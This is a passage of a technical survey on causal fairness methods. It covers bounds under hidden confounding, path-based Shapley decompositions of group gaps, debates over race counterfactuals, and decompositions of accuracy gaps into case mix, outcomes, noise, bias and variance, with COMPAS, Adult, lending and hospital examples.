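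### Hidden causes and uncertain graphs

All of these divisions depend on a graph that the analyst must assume. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, reduce how much must be assumed with a standard fairness model, in which the analyst sorts variables into confounders and mediators without drawing the arrows within each set. They argue that this model is simple to construct and still informative. But the analyst must still decide which set each variable belongs to, and whether any important variable is missing.

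Hidden common causes are the harder problem. A NIPS reviewer pointed out that unobserved variables could confound almost any pair in the COMPAS graph, and that even a randomized experiment cannot test the assumption that the background factors are independent. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic show in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) that models with independent background factors often cannot produce the correct counterfactuals. One reason for concern is how people enter a data set. COMPAS data contain only people who were arrested, so if race and conduct both affect arrest, they can be dependent in the data even if they are independent elsewhere.

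One response to hidden confounding is to report a range for each effect instead of a single number. In *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) calculate the smallest and largest direct, indirect and spurious effects consistent with the analyst's assumption about how strong the confounding might be. In simulations, the ranges contained the true effects as long as the assumed strength was large enough. For an ordinary model in one simulation, the direct effect was between 0.06 and 0.14 and the indirect effect between −0.25 and −0.14. Neither range includes zero, so the direction of each effect was clear despite the uncertainty about its size.

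Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, avoid choosing a strength. Their algorithm samples thousands of causal models that fit the data and the graph, allows for hidden common causes, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 observations, the ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

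The causal graph for COMPAS came partly from the data and partly from background assumptions. It had no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race were zero by construction. The spurious effect of being black on the chance of a high score was between 0.235 and 0.277. This range is narrow because, if race has no causal effect on the score, the spurious effect is simply the observed difference between the groups, which was 0.254. The ranges were much wider for effects that the graph did not reduce to zero or to an observed difference. The direct effect of being over 30 was between −0.235 and 0.001, and the indirect effect of being male was between −0.058 and 0.174.

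Other assumptions can give a much smaller spurious effect. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) used COMPAS data with a graph in which age and sex were the only confounders. It found a spurious effect of −0.026, about 85% of it due to age. This effect compares white defendants with the whole population. As a difference between white and non-white defendants, it would be about 0.04, since roughly two thirds of the defendants were non-white. The two analyses group races differently, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 0.04 and 0.25. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another graph could change their interpretation. They also argue that a spurious path can be unfair when an algorithm uses it, for example by inferring race-related information from a defendant's zip code.

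Both sets of bounds concern predictions or the share of people with high scores, not error rates. Rho and colleagues say they cannot compare their results directly with false positive or false negative rates because their measures do not use the actual outcome. Their algorithm can in principle bound any counterfactual probability for categorical data, so an analyst could apply it to people with a given label, but Rho and colleagues did not do this.

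Some other work bounds measures that depend on the outcome. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) calculates how much measurement errors and biased selection could change an ordinary fairness gap. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) bounds a measure similar to equalized odds, based on the outcome a person would have had under a particular decision. These methods can show whether a gap would remain despite hidden bias, but not how much of it is direct, indirect or spurious.

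### What would it mean to change someone's race?

Some critics reject the counterfactuals themselves. One objection is that race cannot be a cause because nobody can change a person's race. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) replies that experimenters can change how others perceive race, for instance by randomizing the names on job applications. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) similarly separates the protected attribute, which is often impossible to change, from its proxies, some of which people can change.

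The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a deeper objection. As *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) explains it, race is a social construct that summarizes a history of unequal treatment, so switching a defendant's race while holding everything else constant misrepresents what race is. A white defendant with the same schooling, neighbourhood and police record as a black defendant may not be in the same position. The paper concludes that a counterfactual should also change whatever race has affected. In the COMPAS graph, this means changing priors along with race.

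Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that the idea of changing a person's race is even coherent. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of social history, we may not be able to vary it separately from that history. They suggest that supporters of counterfactual fairness may be left only with the view that race is a biological attribute, which few of them would want to defend.

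*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals to avoid treating race as something that can be changed separately from its causes. The analyst keeps the causal rules and asks what earlier circumstances would have had to be different for race to be different, but still needs a way to decide which alternative history is relevant.

The objections are much weaker against the direct term when the classifier is a computer program, because race is then an entry in a data file, and an auditor can change it and run the program again. The result shows how the program uses that entry, which is only part of what racial discrimination might mean. The objections are much stronger against the indirect term, which depends on what a white defendant's criminal record would have been if he had lived as a black man. Better data cannot settle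 that until the analyst has decided which parts of his life would have been different.

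## How is a gap divided among individual causal paths?

When a gap is split into direct, indirect and spurious parts, the indirect part includes every path through a mediator. But race might affect a risk score through a juvenile record, through adult convictions, or through a juvenile record that led to adult convictions, and a court might want to respond differently to each. Pan and colleagues developed a method called FACTS (Fairness-Aware Causal paTh decompoSition) that divides a gap among individual paths like these. They develop it for demographic parity and, in an appendix, extend it to the measures that use the true label. An unrelated fairness method is also called FACTS.

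### Finding the paths

The method starts from a causal graph and lists every active path from the group (A) to the prediction (Ŷ). For demographic parity, these are all the paths without a collider, including those whose arrows do not all point away from A. For example, A ← X1 → Ŷ counts because X1 carries information about the group, even though the group has no effect on X1. Omitting such paths would leave part of the gap unexplained. The graph has no direct path A → Ŷ because the models that Pan and colleagues study do not use the group as an input.

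The search starts with the features next to A and extends each path one feature at a time. It drops any path that contains a collider, since extending that path cannot make it active.

Data often cannot show which way an arrow points. Sometimes the direction doesn't matter, because A → X1 → Ŷ and A ← X1 → Ŷ are both active paths. But if A affects both X1 and X2, and the arrow between X1 and X2 could point either way, then A → X1 → X2 → Ŷ and A → X2 → X1 → Ŷ cannot both exist. Checking every combination of directions would mean up to 2ⁿ graphs for n uncertain arrows. Pan and colleagues instead merge the features concerned into one, which is much faster but prevents the method from separating their contributions.

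### An example with three paths

Suppose a lender's model uses income (X1) and savings (X2), and income affects savings. Three paths lead from the group to the prediction:

- A → income → Ŷ
- A → savings → Ŷ
- A → income → savings → Ŷ

The analyst fits a function that predicts each feature from whatever comes before it on the paths, plus an error term for everything the function misses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the functions might be:

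Income = 0.4 + 0.2A + E₁

Savings = 0.1 + 0.1A + 0.5 × income + E₂

An applicant in group 1 with an income of 0.7 has an error term of 0.1. The analyst holds this term fixed when changing the group, so the same applicant would have an income of 0.5 in group 0.

The value function takes a set of paths as its input. The analyst uses the applicant's real group along the paths in the set and a randomly drawn group along the others, then recalculates the features and the score. If every path uses the real group, the result is the applicant's actual score. The analyst then calculates Shapley values and contributions to the gap as before, with paths instead of features as the players.

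Suppose the score is 2 × income × savings and all error terms are zero. The table shows the score when the chosen paths carry group 1 and the others carry group 0.

| Paths carrying group 1 | Income the model reads | Income that determines savings | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Income | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Savings | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Income → savings | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
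| Income; savings | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Income; income → savings | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Savings; income → savings | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The gap is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. Averaged over the six possible orders, the path through income alone contributes 0.16 and the other two paths contribute 0.10 each. The method draws the group at random for the remaining paths, which gives the same contributions.

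Under the marginal rule, ordinary Shapley values would be 0.16 for income and 0.20 for savings. The paths show that half of the savings share starts with income. Raising incomes in group 0 to group 1's level would therefore also raise savings, and the gap would shrink by 0.24, more than income's own share of 0.16.

### Why path-specific effects do not add up

Researchers had already measured the influence of single paths with path-specific effects. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) defines such an effect as the average change in the outcome when the group changes along the chosen paths and stays at a baseline value along all others. Chiappa and Gillam wanted to remove only the influence of unfair paths on a decision. In the Berkeley admissions case, for example, the university rejected women more often because they applied more often to departments with low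 admission rates, and Chiappa and Gillam do not consider that path unfair.

In a linear model, a path's effect is the product of the coefficients along its arrows, and the effects of all the causal paths add up to the total causal effect. The lender's score is not linear, because it multiplies income by savings. With group 0 as the baseline, the three path-specific effects are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.08, which add up to only 0.28. With group 1 as the baseline, they are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.12, which add up to 0.44. Extra income raises the score more for an applicant who also has savings, so each path's effect depends on the values passed along the other paths. Shapley values average each effect over these cases and therefore add up to 0.36.

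### One person with two incomes

Some rows of the table describe an impossible applicant. When only the path from income to savings carries group 1, the model uses an income of 0.4, but the applicant has the savings that go with an income of 0.6. Income is then a recanting witness, the term for a feature that must take two values at once. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states that, if there are no hidden variables and the error terms are independent, data can identify a path's effect if and only if the path has no recanting witness. The two income paths fail this condition because they start with the same arrow and then separate.

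Pan and colleagues rely on a 1999 theorem that functions with independent error terms can always be constructed. But these functions are usually not unique, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains, and the choice of functions can change how much each path contributes to the gap.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $30,000 and has at least $4,000 in savings. Everyone's savings equal a tenth of their income. Half of group 0 earns $10,000 and half $30,000, while half of group 1 earns $20,000 and half $40,000. The lender approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, so the gap is 0.50.

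One set of functions preserves people's rank, so an applicant in group 0 who earns $30,000 would have earned $40,000 in group 1. This applicant's income is already high enough and only their savings fall short, so the path through savings accounts for the entire 0.50. Another set of functions reverses the ranks, so the same applicant would have earned $20,000. In that case, neither path alone can get anyone approved, and each contributes 0.25. Both sets fit the data perfectly. An ordinary regression, which adds the same amount to everyone's income, would produce the first set. That set seems more plausible, but choosing it relies on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data.

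In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied a substitute effect that can be identified from data. It replaces one of the two conflicting values with a value drawn at random from similar people. If the outcome is linear and the two features do not interact, the substitute equals the original effect. In simulations without those restrictions, the two effects ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56% of cases, depending on the scenario, and had different signs in 5% to 43%. Splitting a gap between paths that share a first arrow is therefore much safer for a nearly linear model than for one with strong interactions.

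### Paths among people with the same label

Error rates are calculated among people with the same true label Y, so the relevant paths are those that are active given Y. Paths that were active before conditioning on Y stay active if they do not pass through Y. Conditioning on Y also opens paths on which Y is a collider, such as A → X1 → Y ← X2 → Ŷ.

This path counts even though A and X2 are unrelated in the population, because they become dependent among people with the same label, just as race and age did among defendants who avoided rearrest. Suppose X1 is income, which is higher in group 1, and X2 is financial discipline, which is equally common in both groups. Repayers in group 0 are then more likely to be disciplined, because people with lower incomes are less likely to repay without discipline. A lender that approves only disciplined applicants would have equal approval rates but a negative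 equal opportunity gap, and all of that gap would come from this path.

To calculate the contributions, Pan and colleagues fit one set of functions to the people with Y = 1 and another to those with Y = 0. In the example, the functions for repayers would predict discipline from income. For equal opportunity, the contribution of path p is then:

Φ(p) = E[φ_p | Y=1, A=1] − E[φ_p | Y=1, A=0]

Here φ_p is the path's Shapley value for one person's score. The same formula with Y = 0 divides the false positive rate gap, and equalized odds requires both calculations. For accuracy, the analyst replaces the score with the weight that the classifier puts on the true label, Yf + (1−Y)(1−f), and averages over everyone in each group:

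Φ(p) = E[φ*_p | A=1] − E[φ*_p | A=0]

The star marks a Shapley value calculated from this new quantity.

The functions no longer describe causes once the analyst conditions on the label. Income does not affect discipline in the example, but it predicts discipline among repayers. Changing A in the repayers' functions also does not show what would have happened to a particular repayer in the other group, since that person might have defaulted. Zhang and Bareinboim needed such counterfactuals and could not identify them for a COMPAS classifier that uses prior convictions. Pan and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the actual repayers in each group, but the contributions they compute for error-rate gaps are then differences between two sets of repayers, not effects of group membership.

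Error rates also require a more detailed graph. The analyst can leave Y out of the graph for demographic parity, but for error rates the direction of each arrow at Y matters. When the analyst conditions on Y, the path through Y is active if X2 affects Y and blocked if Y affects X2.

### What remains of the accuracy gap

Pan and colleagues write in their appendix that accuracy parity also follows if Ŷ and A are independent given Y, which is equalized odds. This is false when base rates differ and the true positive rate differs from the true negative rate. The earlier lender satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7 in both groups, but it has an accuracy gap of 0.06 because the groups' base rates are 0.6 and 0.3.

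The mistake affects the formula for accuracy, because the contributions do not add up to the whole gap. Let m₁ be the average weight on the true label among people with Y = 1 when no path carries their real group, and let m₀ be the same average among people with Y = 0. These averages do not depend on the group, because the error terms are independent of it among people with the same label. One person's contributions add up to the actual weight on their true label minus the weight with no path active. Averaging over group a, with base rate π_a, gives:

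Sum for group a = Accuracy_a − [π_a·m₁ + (1−π_a)·m₀]

Subtracting group 0 from group 1 gives:

Sum of contributions = accuracy gap − (π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

The last term is the residual. Pan and colleagues prove that the contributions add up to the gap for demographic parity, where the average score with no active path is the same in both groups. For accuracy, the corresponding averages are equal only among people with the same label, and the groups contain different shares of each label, so a residual can remain. The gaps in true positive and false positive rates have no residual because each is measured within one label.

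If the equalized-odds lender has no active paths given Y, then m₁ is 0.9 and m₀ is 0.7. The residual is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is the whole gap. Dividing the same gap among features left a smaller residual of 0.042 and assigned 0.018 to the features. The results differ because the feature method compares everyone with the same average score, while the path method uses separate averages for repayers and defaulters. The path method's answer makes more sense here because this lender treats people with the same label alike, whatever their group.

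The original lender has an accuracy gap of 0.04 and groups of equal size. Here m₁ is the average of the two true positive rates (0.70), and m₀ is the average of the two true negative rates (0.75). The residual is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.75) = −0.01, so the paths' contributions add up to 0.04 − (−0.01) = 0.05.

### Tests on simulated and real data

All the experiments by Pan and colleagues concern demographic parity. For equal opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy parity, they give only formulas.

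To check the contributions against known answers, they generated data with ten features and random arrows from the group to the features and between the features. They compared their method with path-specific effects, using an error measure where 0.10 means the errors were about a tenth as large as the true contributions. The two methods performed similarly when the outcome depended linearly on the features. When it did not, their method had an error of 0.10, while path-specific effects had an error of 0.14 for a neural network and 0.20 for boosted decision trees. The results varied considerably over five runs, with a spread of 0.07 around both figures for the trees, so the advantage is plausible but not precisely measured.

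Pan and colleagues also measured how far the contributions fell short of, or exceeded, the full gap, as a share of the gap.

| Data and model | Path-specific effects | Path method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, non-linear, neural network | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Adult, boosted trees | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS, boosted trees | 0.66 | 0.15 |

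The difference is large, but it partly follows from the definitions, since Shapley values, unlike path-specific effects, add up by construction. In real data, the path method missed 6% to 15% of the gap, probably because the fitted error terms, or features that the graph treats as unrelated to the group, still contained information about it. Pan and colleagues approximated the Shapley values by sampling 100 orders, which cannot explain the shortfall because the contributions add up in every order. An analyst can therefore use the shortfall as a rough check on the graph and the fitted functions, although a small shortfall does not show that the graph's arrows are right.

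The table below lists the main paths in two of the data sets. The favourable prediction is an income above $50,000 in the Adult census data and no reoffending in COMPAS. The gaps are men minus women in Adult and white defendants minus other defendants in COMPAS.

| Adult: path from sex | Contribution | COMPAS: path from race | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 0.116 | Age | 0.109 |
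| Weekly hours | 0.024 | Prior crimes | 0.066 |
| Marital status → education | 0.011 | Juvenile record → prior crimes | 0.017 |
| Marital status → hours | 0.010 | Age → juvenile record → prior crimes | 0.005 |
| Relationship | −0.013 | Age → juvenile record | 0.005 |
| Marital status → relationship | −0.031 | Age → prior crimes | −0.017 |

In the COMPAS results, age favours white defendants directly, but the path from age to prior crimes works against them, probably because older people have had more time to collect convictions. A single figure for age or for prior crimes would not show this. Path contributions can be mistaken for effects of race, but the largest, 0.109, is not one. It runs through age, whose connection to race Zhang and Bareinboim would call spurious, and the graph does not specify the direction of that connection.

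These paths may also contribute differently to gaps in error rates than to the demographic parity gap. Marital status favours men by 0.116 in approval rates here, but Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found that it narrowed the gap in true positive rates by 0.15. They used a different model and method, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of conditioning on the label.

### Is the causal graph worth its cost?

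Pan and colleagues object that feature contributions ignore the causal relations between features. The best support for this comes from their third data set, an American nutrition survey of 14,704 people, which they use to predict who survives for 15 years. The path from race through economic status contributes 0.0324 to the gap between white and non-white people. Economic status also affects the sedimentation rate, a blood measure of inflammation, and this longer path contributes another 0.0031.

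Ordinary Shapley values assign 0.0318 to economic status and 0.0099 to the sedimentation rate. Asymmetric Shapley values, which put causes before effects, assign them 0.0355 and 0.0061. They differ because the asymmetric method credits the longer path to the feature where it starts (0.0324 + 0.0031 = 0.0355), while the ordinary method credits it to the last feature before the prediction. The objection therefore applies fully to ordinary Shapley values but only partly to asymmetric ones, which use causal order but combine all paths that start from the same feature.

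*Shapley Flow* (2020), the source of Pan and colleagues' method for fitting functions and error terms, instead assigns credit to each arrow in the graph. An arrow's credit combines all the paths that use it, so this approach is less suitable for judging whether a particular path is acceptable.

Dividing the gap among paths adds only modestly to what ordinary Shapley values would show in these data. In all three data sets, the largest contribution comes from a path with only one feature (or one merged group of features), which ordinary Shapley values would probably also have ranked first. The longer paths matter more for choosing a remedy, since treating inflammation and reducing poverty are very different policies.

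The graph is often uncertain. For Adult and the nutrition survey, Pan and colleagues used graphs from earlier papers. For COMPAS, they ran an algorithm that infers arrows from the data, then corrected some directions by hand. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three such algorithms to the Adult data and looked for paths to recorded income. One graph had a direct arrow from sex and several indirect paths through marital status, relationship, type of employer and hours. Another had a direct arrow from sex but no path from race. The third had only one fully directed path, from marital status. No path from sex, race, age or marital status appeared in all three graphs.

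*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared the graphs inferred by four algorithms with one drawn by a medical expert, using data on 299 patients with heart failure. The best algorithm found only 10 of the expert's 27 connections. When one of the inferred graphs replaced the expert's, the estimated direct effect of gender on predicted death changed from −6.9% to 3.2% and the indirect effect from −4.5% to 5.0%, although the estimates under the expert's graph were too noisy for their signs to mean much. Every feature except one moved from the indirect part to the spurious part. The expert's graph is also an imperfect standard, since it reflects one person's judgment and contains cycles, which these algorithms do not allow.

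The path method is less sensitive to some of these errors than a split into indirect and spurious parts. If the arrow between group and age points the wrong way, age moves between the indirect and spurious parts, but the path through age alone keeps the same function and the same contribution. Errors in the order of the features matter more. If savings affected income in the lender's data, instead of the reverse, part of income's contribution would start with savings, and a policy of raising incomes would reduce the gap less than the analyst expected.

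A sensible compromise is to calculate the feature contributions first, since they need no graph, and to use paths when a decision depends on how one feature affects another. The analyst should then repeat the path calculation with every graph that seems defensible. For causal fairness claims in general, Zanna and colleagues similarly recommend that an auditor record which findings hold under all plausible graphs and be willing to report that a question remains unresolved.

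### Later work on error-rate gaps

Later research still concentrates on gaps in decisions. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) examines a 7.9-percentage-point racial gap in mortgage denials in New York State in 2022. It attributes 1.9 points to a direct effect and 6.1 to applicants' finances, including 2.4 points through debt-to-income ratios and 1.6 through credit scores. The analysis scales the estimated effects of the separate financial paths so that they add up to the total. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) applies Shapley values to the direct, indirect and spurious parts so that they do not depend on the order of the changes. It divides the demographic parity gap and the loss of predictive performance from removing each part, but it does not divide error-rate gaps.

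The closest test on error rates seems to be a small one in Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* (2025), which presents software that uses Zhang and Bareinboim's formulas and applies it to a logistic regression trained on COMPAS data. False positive rates for black and white defendants differed by 41 percentage points, of which the software attributed about 30 to a direct effect of race and 11 to spurious connections through age and gender. False negative rates differed by about 42 points, with 27 attributed to the direct effect and 16 to spurious connections.

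These results include no indirect paths because Mahajan had to remove all the mediators, including prior convictions, to make the other two parts identifiable. Removing them changed the model under study. With the mediators included, the gaps were smaller, at 25 points for false positives and 31 for false negatives. Without prior convictions, the model probably relied more on race as a substitute, which would exaggerate the direct effect. On the Adult data, the model without mediators predicted a low income for everyone, so there was no error-rate gap to divide.

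## Where does a gap in accuracy between groups come from?

A model may be less accurate for one group because that group contains more people whose outcomes are hard to predict (a difference in case mix). It may also be less accurate because people with the same features have different outcomes in the two groups. Several methods are designed to distinguish these causes, and others to find the reasons behind them.

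### Harder cases or different outcomes

Suppose a lender's applicants are either easy cases with long credit records or hard cases with short ones.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Error rate, easy | Error rate, hard | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Group 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Group 1's error rate is 0.25 and group 0's is 0.14, so the accuracy gap is −0.11. If group 1 kept its mix of cases but had group 0's error rate on each type of case, its overall error rate would be 0.5×0.1 + 0.5×0.3 = 0.20. The change in mix therefore adds 0.06 to the error rate (from 0.14 to 0.20), and the different outcomes add 0.05 (from 0.20 to 0.25).

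Changing the outcomes first gives a different answer. With group 0's mix and group 1's error rates, the overall error rate would be 0.16, so outcomes add 0.02 and mix adds 0.09. The two answers differ by 0.03, which is group 1's extra share of hard cases (0.3) times its extra error rate on them (0.1). This part of the gap exists only because the groups differ in both.

A lender that wants to help group 1 can avoid choosing an order by considering each change alone. Giving group 1 the same mix as group 0 would lower its overall error rate by 0.09, and giving it the same error rates as group 0 would lower its overall rate by 0.05. These figures add up to more than the gap because each includes the shared 0.03.

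If the lender applies one formula to everybody, two applicants with the same features get the same decision. The error rate at those features can then differ between groups only if applicants with those features are more likely to repay in one group than in the other. But "hard cases" is a broad category, and if group 1's short credit records are shorter than group 0's, dividing it more finely would move some of the outcome part into the mix part. Unrecorded features, such as family wealth, have the opposite effect, because they make people who look alike in the data repay at different rates. Errors in the labels can do the same.

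### Death rates and wages

Demographers had the same problem when they compared death rates in populations of different ages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the solution to a 1955 paper by Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago. Let s be the share of a group in category k and r the rate in that category. Then:

Mix = Σ_k (s_k1 − s_k0) × (r_k1 + r_k0)/2

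Rates = Σ_k (r_k1 − r_k0) × (s_k1 + s_k0)/2

For the lender, these formulas attribute 0.075 to mix and 0.035 to outcomes, each halfway between the values that the two orders give. With only two causes, this is also the Shapley division. The earlier split of the accuracy gap by base rate and error rates uses the same formula, with the true label as the category. Kitagawa also described a version that reports the shared part separately, which here would give 0.06 for mix, 0.02 for outcomes and 0.03 for the shared part.

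In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a similar method for wages, and neither cited Kitagawa. The method fits a separate wage regression for each group. Suppose men earn $10 an hour plus $2 for each year of experience, while women earn $10 plus $1.50. If men average 10 years of experience and women 8, their average wages are $30 and $22. At the average return of $1.75 a year, men's two extra years explain $3.50 of the $8 gap, and the difference in returns accounts for the other $4.50. Using men's return instead would make the explained part $4, and using women's would make it $3. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that this method matches Kitagawa's when the outcome is yes or no, every feature is categorical, and the regression is an ordinary linear one.

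Oaxaca interpreted the part due to different coefficients as discrimination. That is justified only if the regression includes everything else that affects pay and differs between men and women. The explained part can also reflect discrimination, for example if women have less experience because employers dismissed them more often.

Dividing the unexplained part among characteristics is even harder. In the example, starting pay is equal, so the whole $4.50 seems to come from the return to experience. But if the analyst counts experience from the fifth year, men start at $20 and women at $17.50. Then $2.50 of the unexplained part moves to starting pay and only $2 remains with experience, even though nobody's wage has changed.

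### Three terms and a score for each feature

A linear regression is often a poor description of a machine learning model's errors. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, present a method that does not need one. They compare the population that a model comes from (group 0 here) with another population where someone wants to use it (group 1), but the calculation also works for two demographic groups. The analyst separates baseline variables, such as age and sex, from the other features, such as diagnoses, and then changes group 0 into group 1 in three steps:

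1. Replace the distribution of the baseline variables with group 1's.
2. Replace the distribution of the other features among people with the same baseline variables.
3. Replace the outcomes among people with the same features.

The change in error rate at each step is one term, and the three terms add up to the gap. Outcomes always come last, so the lender's gap would split into 0.06 for features and 0.05 for outcomes. The group itself cannot be one of the features, because then nobody in group 0 would match anyone in group 1.

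To divide the second and third terms among features, Feng and colleagues imagine partial shifts, in which only some features change. For the second term, the chosen features take on group 1's distribution, and the remaining features depend on them as they do in group 0. This assumes that the chosen features come before the others causally, as a family history of disease comes before a patient's own diagnoses. For the third term, the analyst starts with each person's risk according to group 0's data and adjusts it using only the chosen features and the baseline variables. For example, if a hospital schedules extra follow-up visits for heart failure patients with kidney failure, only those patients' risk of readmission needs adjusting.

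The score for a set of features s is:

v(s) = 1 − E[(Δ_s − Δ)²] / E[Δ²]

Here Δ is the actual change in the error rate for people with particular characteristics, and Δ_s is the change that the partial shift would produce. The averages are over group 1. The score is 1 if the partial shift reproduces every change and 0 if it does no better than assuming no change. Shapley values then divide the score among the features. The method gives no scores for the baseline variables.

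A feature's score is not its share of the gap, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that the feature accounts for 60% of it. The score also does not show whether the feature widens or narrows the gap. Suppose differences in outcomes between the groups raise the error rate by 0.20 for the half of group 1 with low incomes and lower it by 0.20 for the other half. The two changes cancel, so the outcome term is zero, but a partial shift in income that reproduces both changes scores 1.

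Feng and colleagues chose this score because a change in average performance can point to the wrong feature. In one simulation, the first of two features affected the second, and only the first feature's distribution changed directly. Their method correctly ranked the first feature higher, while three other methods ranked the second higher.

In another simulation, the features had the same distributions in both populations but different effects on the outcome. One feature's coefficient changed sign, from 0.4 to −0.4, and another's shrank from 2 to 0.8. A comparison of coefficients put the feature that shrank at the top, but Feng and colleagues' method ranked the one that changed sign higher. The feature with the larger coefficient dominated the original risk, so its weaker effect probably looked like a general recalibration, which the method counts separately. The model performed best when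 it was revised using the top one, two or three features from their method, rather than the same number from another method.

They also report that a version of the Oaxaca-Blinder method behaved oddly in this simulation, and they attribute this to its linear model. A simpler explanation is that this version multiplies the change in each coefficient by the feature's average, which is about zero for every feature in the simulation. The results would therefore be close to zero however much the coefficients changed. This is the same problem as choosing where to start counting years of experience.

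Feng and colleagues also provide confidence intervals. The difficult step is estimating the error rate that group 1's features would produce with group 0's outcomes. One approach is to model group 0's error rate at each set of features and average it over group 1. Another is to reweight group 0 to resemble group 1. Estimates from flexible models usually improve too slowly with more data for either approach alone to give valid intervals, so Feng and colleagues use each to correct the other.

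For the lender, suppose the model estimates group 0's error rate on hard cases as 0.25 instead of 0.30. The estimate for group 1's mix is then 0.175 instead of 0.20. Hard cases make up 20% of group 0 and need a weight of 2.5 to match group 1's mix, so the correction for the 0.05 underestimate is 0.05 × 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.025, which brings the estimate back to 0.20. Even with a wrong weight of 2, the corrected estimate would be 0.195. In simulations, as the samples grew, the share of corrected 90% intervals that contained the true values approached 90%, while the share of uncorrected intervals did not.

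### Readmissions and insurance

Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether patients will return to a large American hospital within 30 days. The model was 70% accurate for patients in general but 53% accurate for those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in features rather than outcomes. Nearly every feature had a significantly different average in the two populations, so comparing averages would not have helped identify the features responsible. The method singled out two diagnoses, drug-induced or toxic conditions and mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. With 3,750 patients in each population, the intervals were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

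The second case had a different cause. A neural network trained on low-income people under 65 in Nebraska predicted who had public health insurance. Its accuracy was 84% there and 66% in Louisiana, mainly because people with the same features had different outcomes in the two states. Income had by far the highest score, and the order of the other features was unclear. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may be responsible, but different state rules about who qualifies for public insurance seem at least as likely. The scores can't show which explanation is correct.

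Retraining on data reweighted to resemble the new population may help when the features differ but the outcomes do not. When the outcomes differ, the developer needs labelled data from the new population. A difference in recorded diagnoses might also reflect how doctors fill in records, which a hospital could change without modifying the model.

### Noise, bias and variance

Splitting a gap into mix and outcomes does not show why a model makes more errors on hard cases. They may be impossible to predict from the available features, or the model may have learned them badly. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate these possibilities by imagining many models trained on different random samples. They divide each group's error rate into three parts:

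- Noise comes from errors that even the best possible prediction from the available features would make.
- Bias comes from differences between that best prediction and the one that most of the models make.
- Variance comes from disagreement among the models.

The gap is the sum of the differences between groups in these three parts. The same division works for false positive and false negative rates.

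Suppose 80% of applicants of a certain kind would repay. The best prediction is to approve them all, which is wrong 20% of the time. If nine models in ten approve them and one rejects them, the average error rate is 0.9×0.2 + 0.1×0.8 = 0.26. The bias is zero because most models make the best prediction. The variance is 0.10, which leaves 0.16 for the noise term. This is below 0.20 because the model that rejects them is right about the applicants who would default. For classification errors, then, the noise term depends partly on the model and does not always cancel when one compares two models, although Chen and colleagues say it does. It cancels exactly only for squared errors.

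New features that predict the outcome better in the worse-served group can reduce a difference in noise. A more flexible model can reduce a difference in bias, and more training examples, especially from the group with the higher variance, can reduce a difference in variance. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap without more information or some added bias or variance. They therefore prefer collecting more data to making predictions worse for one group.

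For example, Chen and colleagues used the Adult census data to train a model that predicted whether a person's income was above $50,000. Its error rate was about 0.085 higher for men than for women. The false negative rate was 0.388 for men and 0.448 for women, and the false positive rate was 0.111 for men and 0.033 for women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negatives by 40%. Extrapolating to unlimited data, they estimated that gaps of about 0.04 in false negatives and 0.08 in false positives would remain. More data of the same kind would therefore narrow the gap in false negatives but have almost no effect on the gap in false positives.

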